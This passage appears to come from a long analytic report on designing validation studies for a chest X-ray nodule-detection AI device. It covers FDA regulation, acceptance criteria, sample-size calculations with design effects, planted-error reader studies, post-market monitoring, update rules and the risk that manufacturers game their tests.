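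Existing products already draw the boxes, including Samsung's Auto Lung Nodule Detection, which FDA (2021) cleared under its regulation for medical image analyzers. The regulation, set out in FDA's *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020), covers software that directs a clinician's attention to parts of an image, but not software intended to recommend a diagnosis. A draft that includes "probable cancer" would clearly fall outside the regulation, and even a plain description of a nodule might raise questions about whether it applies. The manufacturer should therefore ask FDA which rules apply before it designs a study.

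### The safety claim

Suppose hospitals use the device on 100,000 X-rays a year, and 1,000 of them show a nodule that needs a CT scan. The device marks the nodule in 850 and misses it in 150. When a panel of radiologists reads those 150 X-rays without the software, most members find the nodule in 100 of them and few find it in the other 50.

| Device error | What the manufacturer claims | Harm if the radiologist accepts the error |
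|---|---|---|
| Omits a nodule that most radiologists can see | Radiologists add it at least 80% of the time | Later diagnosis of a possible cancer |
| Marks healthy tissue | Radiologists dismiss the mark at least half the time | A needless CT scan |
| Omits a nodule that few radiologists can see | Nothing | Later diagnosis of a possible cancer |

If radiologists correct 80% of the visible omissions, 20 patients a year go home without the scan they need. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* notes that early detection of lung cancer can significantly affect treatment and prognosis, and that missed lung cancer is one of the most common reasons for malpractice claims against radiologists. The manufacturer can't count on radiologists to find the 50 faint nodules, so it has to show that the software's overall benefit justifies those misses.

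The closest published experiment suggests that 80% is a demanding target. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, had radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, once unaided and three times with what they believed were real AI products. The supposed AI labelled the X-rays of four lung cancers as normal. Radiologists failed to request a CT scan for 2.7% of these cancers unaided, and for between 20.7% and 33.0% with the AI. The 20.7% came from the version that drew boxes on the X-rays it labelled abnormal, but the radiologists always used that version last, so practice may have lowered the figure. The results come from only five radiologists and four cancers.

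### Acceptance criteria

The manufacturer turns the claim into criteria and fixes them before anyone reads a test case:

| What the study measures | Criterion |
|---|---|
| Visible omissions that radiologists correct | Above 80% |
| False marks that they dismiss | Above 50% |
| Correct outputs that they override | Below 10% |
| Nodules found when the device omits them, compared with unaided reading | No more than 10 percentage points lower |
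| Overall accuracy with the device's real outputs | Better than unaided reading |

For the first four rows, a one-sided 95% confidence bound has to clear the threshold. An observed rate of 81% would not be enough to show that the true rate is above 80%.

The limit on overriding correct outputs stops radiologists from passing the test by distrusting every output. It can't be zero, because radiologists also disagree with one another. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading* reports that they do so on 1–3% of X-rays in an ordinary mix of cases. The last row is there because FDA's regulation requires evidence that the device improves reader performance, not just that it does no harm.

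There seem to be no accepted values for any of these thresholds. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), its guidance on reader studies for detection aids, asks manufacturers to specify success criteria in the protocol but gives no minimum override rate. A manufacturer could start from its risk analysis and ask radiologists and patients how many uncorrected omissions they would tolerate. It could then ask FDA to review the protocol before the study begins, as FDA recommends. A minimum published by a radiology society would be better, because a manufacturer working alone has an incentive to choose a threshold that its device can meet.

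### How many radiologists, and how many errors

A conventional human factors test has about 15 users. Suppose each reads one case in which the device omitted a nodule, and all 15 correct the omission. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁵, which falls to 5% when p is about 18%. The 95% upper confidence bound on the miss rate is therefore about 18%, which barely supports a claim that radiologists correct at least 80% of omissions. A single miss among the 15 would raise the bound to 28%, which is too high to support that claim.

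For a blatant error, such as a draft that ignores a 4 cm mass, the manufacturer might want to show a miss rate below 5%. This takes 59 independent observations without a miss, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%.

It is cheaper to show each radiologist several errors, but a careless reader tends to miss more than one, so repeated answers from the same person provide less information than answers from different people. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect:

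design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of errors per reader, and ρ is the correlation between two answers from the same reader. With 10 errors each and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. Thirty radiologists provide 300 observations, which are equivalent to about 107 independent ones.

Even 107 is too generous if all 30 radiologists see the same 10 omissions, because some nodules are harder to find than others. FDA recommends allowing for this, and Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, provide free software that does so when calculating sample sizes. Suppose two radiologists' answers about the same nodule also have a correlation of 0.2. The effective number of observations, n, is then roughly:

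1/n = 0.2/readers + 0.2/nodules + 0.6/observations

| Different nodules omitted | Radiologists who see each omission | Effective observations from 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 35 |
| 60 | 5 | 83 |
| 300 | 1 | 107 |

This plan uses 60 nodules. The 300 omissions are not independent and are equivalent to 83 independent observations, so the radiologists have to correct at least 262 of the 300 (87%) to show that the true correction rate is above 80%. An analyst who treated the omissions as independent would set the pass mark too low, at 252.

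If radiologists truly correct 90% of omissions, the study has about an 80% chance of passing. If they correct 85%, they meet the claim, but the study will still fail more than two-thirds of the time. Doubling the number of radiologists and nodules would raise the effective sample size from 83 to 167, while doubling the errors per radiologist and the nodules would raise it only to 107.

These correlations are guesses, so the manufacturer should estimate them in a pilot and use the values from the actual data in the final analysis. If answers from the same reader have a correlation of 0.4, the pass mark rises to 267. A mixed model that treats readers and cases as random effects suits yes-or-no answers. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* used generalized linear mixed models for its sensitivity and specificity results.

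Each radiologist also judges 180 correct outputs, for a total of 5,400 judgments. With the same correlation of 0.2 between a reader's answers, these are equivalent to only about 147 independent observations, even before allowing for differences between cases. To show that the true override rate is below 10%, the observed rate can be no higher than just under 6%.

The comparison with unaided reading uses the same 300 pairs of radiologist and nodule. Suppose the aided and unaided answers differ in 16% of pairs and the design effect is 2. Even if the device did no harm, the study would have only about a 45% chance of ruling out a loss of 5 points or more. With a 10-point margin, the chance is about 92%. *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?*, which compared AI models with radiologists on 1,847 Japanese screening examinations, used a 5-point margin. Ten points is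 uncomfortably wide, since it would allow 10 more omissions in every 100 to go uncorrected, but it is narrow enough to detect a loss as large as the one Bernstein and colleagues found, which was at least 18 points.

### Two studies instead of one

FDA accepts test sets with a higher share of diseased cases and unusually hard cases, but advises against choosing cases by how the device performed on them. The advice makes sense for estimating the device's overall benefit, since a test set full of its failures would make it look worse than it is. But the advice conflicts with a study designed to show radiologists wrong outputs.

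The simplest solution is to run a conventional reader study with the device's real outputs for the accuracy criterion, and a separate study with planted errors for the other criteria. The conventional study may need fewer radiologists. In an example based on an MRI study, Hillis and Schartz calculate that detecting a difference of 0.05 in the area under the curve, with 80% power, takes 213 cases with five readers or 170 with six. They recommend at least four readers. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, a study in Singapore, used 17 readers and 500 cases.

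### Conditions of the test

The 30 radiologists should resemble the device's future users, including trainees if they will use it. None should work for the manufacturer and, as FDA advises, none should have helped establish the correct diagnoses.

To get used to the device, they first spend four weeks reading 25 archived X-rays each working day with its unaltered outputs, about 500 cases in total. Four weeks is a compromise, because reliance may keep growing for months. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithm assistance and found that only 51 dealt with repeated exposure.

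Each radiologist then reads 200 X-rays at about one a minute. Forty contain a nodule, which the device fails to mark in 10 cases. The other 160 contain none, but the device marks healthy tissue in 10 of them. Every nodule appears on 20 radiologists' lists. The researchers remove the mark for 5 of these radiologists and leave it for the other 15, so they can compare responses to right and wrong outputs on the same image. A phone call or a colleague's question interrupts each session at set points. Errors are still far more common than in a clinic, so the catch rate is probably higher than in routine work.

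The same radiologists also read their lists without the device, half of them before their weeks of practice with it and half after the aided test. The aided and unaided readings are at least four weeks apart, the minimum gap FDA recommends to limit the effects of memory. If the second group does markedly worse unaided than the first, using the device may have reduced their skill, although with 15 radiologists in each group the comparison could detect only a large difference.

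In Bernstein and colleagues' experiment, when the AI wrongly called an X-ray abnormal, radiologists requested a needless scan in 86.0% of cases if they thought the AI's result would stay in the patient's file, and in 80.5% if they thought it would not. The study team should therefore tell radiologists that the result will be saved if customers' systems will save it. Bernstein and colleagues also excluded one of their six radiologists, who had doubted the cover story. Excluding one in six would remove five readers from this study, so the main analysis should include everyone, and a separate analysis should leave out those who were suspicious.

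### After the device goes on sale

The manufacturer takes its baseline from the third to the eighth week at each hospital, for the reasons given in the discussion of usage logs. It then watches four signals:

| Signal | Trigger | Who acts first |
|---|---|---|
| Visible omissions that a later CT scan reveals | 8 or more uncorrected in a year | Both, by auditing the cases |
| Drafts signed without opening the X-ray | More than 1% in a month | Hospital |
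| Review time for similar X-rays | Down 30% from baseline | Hospital, by auditing a sample of reports |
| Errors caught in a yearly session with archived cases | 10 points below the validation result | Manufacturer |

The trigger of eight misses assumes that about a third of the 100 patients with a visible omission later have a CT scan for some other reason, which gives 33 known cases a year across all hospitals. If radiologists miss 10% of omissions, the rate the study hoped to show, eight or more misses will occur in about 1% of years. If the miss rate rises to 30%, the chance of reaching the trigger within a year is about 82%. But if it rises to 20%, the limit of the safety claim, the chance is one in three. That low chance is the main reason for the yearly session, or for planting errors in live work. Patients who have later scans may also differ from those who don't, a problem FDA calls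 verification bias.

Hospitals could also look for corrections added to signed reports, though this will catch few errors. Kaviani, Digumarthy and colleagues (2022), in *Performance of a Chest Radiography AI Algorithm*, searched a database of 13 million radiology reports and found 3,469 chest X-ray reports with an addendum. After they excluded addenda that only fixed typing errors or similar slips, 279 patients remained. Such cases are more useful for testing than for finding errors, because someone has already recognised the mistake.

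If several hospitals introduce the device at about the same time, they could use the design that Wang and Baiocchi propose. In this design, some radiologists start early, some start late, some stop using the device after a period, and small groups use it throughout or not at all. The hospitals can measure the effect of habituation by comparing long-standing users with people using the device for the first time that month, and any loss of skill by comparing those who have just stopped with those who never started. The design needs more radiologists than a simple comparison does, and it assumes the software stays the same throughout.

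### After a software update

The manufacturer can't rely on radiologists to notice that an update has changed how the device fails. Harrison.ai, an Australian company, petitioned FDA to exempt some radiology AI from review before sale, arguing in part that radiologists readily detect such changes. FDA denied the petition on 1 April 2026. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports the agency's reply that the patient's true condition may not be known before the software's output leads to a misdiagnosis.

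Before each update, the manufacturer should run both versions on a hidden set of X-rays and list the nodules that only the old version marks. If there are few, and they resemble the old omissions, the manufacturer can tell radiologists what has changed and restart the baseline. If the new version misses a different kind of nodule, such as those behind the heart, the manufacturer should run a smaller version of the planted-error study with omissions of that kind. It could write this rule into a predetermined change control plan, the route FDA suggested to Harrison.ai for some of the company's aims.

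### Who acts when engagement falls

US rules for this type of device leave much of this work optional. When FDA wrote the 2020 regulation, a commenter asked it to require data from use after sale, periodic retraining of clinicians, and quality checks. FDA declined, partly because it had received no reports of problems with these devices in ten years. But over-reliance rarely produces an incident that anyone would report, so the lack of reports is weak evidence about it. FDA has since shown more interest, and in 2025 it requested views on monitoring, including what should trigger a reassessment and how clinicians use AI in practice (Yoo and Bailey, *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*).

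For now, a contract has to divide the duties. The manufacturer is responsible for the display, training material, updates and analysis across hospitals. The hospital is responsible for staffing, the time allowed per case and conversations with individual radiologists. The hospital also has to supply scans and signed reports because, as RSNA pointed out in its comments on the petition, manufacturers have uneven access to data from real patients.

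The number of hospitals affected suggests who should act. If the catch rate drops at one hospital out of ten, the cause is probably local, such as a longer worklist. If it drops at most of them, the manufacturer should look at the device first. The contract should also set a deadline. If the catch rate is still below 80% after, say, three months, the manufacturer either turns off the drafted sentences or has the software withhold its output until the radiologist has recorded a first judgement.

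In *Human-Clinical AI Agent Collaboration*, Kadem and Al-Khazraji propose that the software handle this step by pausing when bodily signals such as pupil size suggest that the clinician isn't engaged. They present no test of the idea, and the evidence for such signals is too weak to justify using them to switch a device on and off during a shift.

### Cost and gaming

Readers in *Validation of a Deep Learning Model for Detecting Chest Pathologies* took about 13 seconds per chest X-ray unaided and 11 with AI. Checking and signing a report takes longer, so this plan allows a minute per X-ray. Each radiologist then spends about 8 hours practising with the device and nearly 7 on the two test lists. For 30 radiologists, that is about 450 hours, or $135,000 at an assumed $300 an hour, excluding the cost of preparing cases and running the conventional reader study. Harrison.ai already calls US requirements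 "burdensome", according to Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices*.

A manufacturer under this pressure could make the test easier in ways that a summary wouldn't reveal. It could plant only obvious errors, recruit enthusiasts, or have participants practice on the same kinds of omission the day before. It could also repeat the study until it passed. If radiologists truly correct exactly 80% of omissions, a single study has a 5% chance of passing by luck, but the chance that at least one of four studies passes is 19%. An independent panel should therefore choose the errors, and the manufacturer should register the protocol and report every study it starts.

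A small company could run the study with 15 radiologists and 30 nodules, which gives about 42 effective observations. To support the 80% claim, the radiologists would have to correct 136 of 150 omissions (91%). If the company claimed only 70%, the pass mark would fall to 123 (82%), but the safety case would have to allow for 30 uncorrected omissions a year instead of 20.

Remote testing would also save money. In *An International Non-Inferiority Study for the Benchmarking of AI*, 204 radiologists from 11 countries read cases on a web platform. A company that tested remotely would lose control over the radiologists' screens and interruptions, so it might test most of them remotely and a few in a real reading room to see whether the results agree.

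A hospital group or radiology society could hold a library of X-rays with known diagnoses, and companies could share the cost. FDA's advice on reusing test data would apply. The organization holding the library should keep adding cases, limit how often anyone uses each one, bring in new readers for each study, and keep the images away from the people who train the software.

A small company probably can't skip the study and promise to monitor the device instead. Harrison.ai's petition would have replaced FDA's review with whatever monitoring after sale manufacturers judged sufficient. FDA denied it, partly because of the limitations of such monitoring, according to *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* in Becker's Hospital Review.
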